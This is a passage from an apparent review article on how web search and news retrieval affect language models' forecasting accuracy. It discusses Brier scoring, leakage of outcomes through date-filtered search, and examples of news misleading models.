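Forecasting is the easiest of the three fields to score, because the world eventually supplies the answer. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the score is

(f − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that Alder will outgrow Birch next year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

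A little algebra connects the score to the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that the available evidence justifies. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster reasons perfectly, and better news coverage shrinks it by pushing p towards 0 or 1. The second is the penalty for misjudging the evidence. Forecasters do best by setting f equal to p, so the score rewards honest probabilities.

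A model's overall score can improve even as its judgment gets worse. Suppose a model without news rightly gives every question 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). News then justifies forecasts of 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, which would score 0.16. If the model overreacts to the news and answers 95% and 5%, it scores 0.18. This is much better than 0.25, but the model now makes an error of judgment that it didn't make without the news.

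### Taking search away

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searches for news, summarizes the articles and asks GPT-4 for a probability. They tested it on 914 questions from forecasting sites. Removing the news worsened GPT-4's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.206, while the combined forecasts of the sites' users scored 0.149. News therefore closed about a third of the gap between the model and the users.

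Other work from that year found the opposite. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), adding news sources gave a worse score than a single plain prompt. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) attributes such results partly to rigid methods, in which a model writes a few queries at the start and receives whatever comes back. When the paper's own model could search repeatedly, search made a large difference.

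| Brier score | Without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Halawi and colleagues) | 0.206 | 0.186 | 10% |
| *AIA Forecaster* | 0.116 | 0.085 | 27% |
| *AIA Forecaster*, also given market prices | 0.103 | 0.075 | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Tao and colleagues) | 0.266 | 0.208 | 22% |

The three studies use different questions, so their scores can't be compared with one another.

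Tests on past events have a serious weakness, because a search run today can turn up the outcome. The usual protection is to accept only pages dated before the forecast, but a site can rewrite a match preview as a match report and keep the old date. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often date filters let outcomes through. From 14 September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. After the questions closed, they repeated the searches with date filters. The filtered results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

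Leaks may therefore account for some of the gain in the other studies. They can't explain the last row of the table, because GPT-6.1 Sol read only results recorded while each question was open. Without those results, it scored worse than someone who answers 50% every time. Missing information alone can't explain that score, since a forecaster with no information can always answer 50%. The model was overconfident, and the evidence must have either reduced that overconfidence or reduced the uncertainty by enough to outweigh the overconfidence.

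*FutureSim* (2026) gives a clearer sign that search can improve judgment itself. GPT-5.5 revised its forecasts as simulated days passed. It grew more confident even without new evidence, until its forecasts were worse than the baseline. Becoming more confident without new evidence is a reasoning error. Repeated search largely prevented it, but a single search did not and also left the model badly overconfident.

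All the models that Tao and colleagues tested were less accurate than the market. In the cases where a model was furthest behind, public information that it had missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did, though this ratio may not hold for ordinary cases. Changing the search service moved a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Finding the evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as judgment in forecasting.

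### Where search helps least

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 150 markets at five points between opening and closing. They compare each model's Brier score with the market's:

skill = 1 − (model's score / market's score)

Search raised every model's overall skill but lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. The average gain was 0.06 on the first day of a market and 1.18 just before it closed.

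Two things besides useful news may add to the late gain. Searches for past events are more likely to leak the outcome when the outcome is near. The market's score is also very low by then, so dividing by it magnifies small changes. Lowering the model's score by 0.02 adds 0.1 to its skill if the market scores 0.20, but 0.5 if the market scores 0.04.

The effect of search also varied by subject. Search helped all ten models on economics and sports but hurt seven on politics. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell far behind it with search (−0.484). Each subject had only 30 markets, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so a few surprising results could explain these differences.

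Search improves forecasts about research only slightly, even for models of late 2026. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed studies and predicted how they would turn out. The agents included versions of GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. A model that saw only the starting paper and the agents' registered plans predicted almost as well. The agents' reading and searching improved the Brier score by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.021 to a loss of 0.009. *RAP* (2026), a study of how much attention research topics receive, found that agents gained less from search when they predicted future attention than when they described the present.

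### Errors that news introduces

Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten news snippets for each of 150 questions. Average accuracy across all models and subjects hardly changed, at 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it. But accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment. These shifts are uncertain because each subject had 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

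The Brier scores are less useful. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. The prompt asked for a "confidence" but didn't make clear whether this meant confidence in the answer or the probability of a yes.

The paper's examples of how news misleads models are more informative:

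- **Rumour.** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model without news answered no. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered yes. The tariffs had to be in force by the deadline, and they weren't.
- **Change of meaning.** Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. Its snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so it answered a question about trucks.
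- **Recent reports.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would stand above 6,050 on 13 June, a model without news answered no. With reports of record highs, it put the chance at 54% and answered yes, wrongly.

The first two are clear mistakes. The model treated a possibility as a fact in one and read about the wrong subject in the other. The third may not be a mistake, because an index close to a threshold has a fair chance of crossing it and 54% is only slightly above even odds. Karkar and Chopra call it recency bias, meaning that the model gives recent news more weight than longer trends, but they would need many such cases to show that it overreacts.

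*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) offers broader evidence of overreaction by comparing how models and human forecasters revised their forecasts after the same news. Small models trained from DeepSeek-R1 often changed their forecasts when people did not. Giving two of them the full sequence of news instead of only the latest item made this worse. However, people aren't always right to leave a forecast unchanged, and larger models may behave differently.

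### Whether the three fields agree

Retrieval improved most forecasts, left GPT-4o's medical answers about the same and kept hallucinations low in legal work without deepening the analysis. Much of this disagreement may come from what the models already knew and how they searched, rather than from the fields themselves. Forecasting questions concern events after a model's training, so news gives it information it could not have learned. Medical exams mostly test settled knowledge, which GPT-4o already had. Kim and colleagues also used one-shot retrieval, and forecasting models likewise gained little or nothing from rigid searches before they could search repeatedly.

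The measures differ too. A Brier score combines every kind of failure into one number, whereas hallucination counts leave out dull or shallow analysis, so a legal memo can be free of hallucinations and still be bad advice. On SciConBench, search barely helped once the models had to reach the conclusion themselves, which looks more like the medical result than the forecasting one.

The fields give conflicting evidence on the common view that grounding leaves reasoning errors untouched. The law trial fits this view, since only the reasoning model deepened the analysis. *FutureSim* counts against it, because search reduced a model's unfounded confidence. The forecasting evidence is stronger because it compares the same model with and without search, while the law trial compares two different products. Rerunning the trial with a single model would show whether the law result holds in a fair comparison.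 Four groups of students would use that model, with or without legal sources and with or without extended reasoning.
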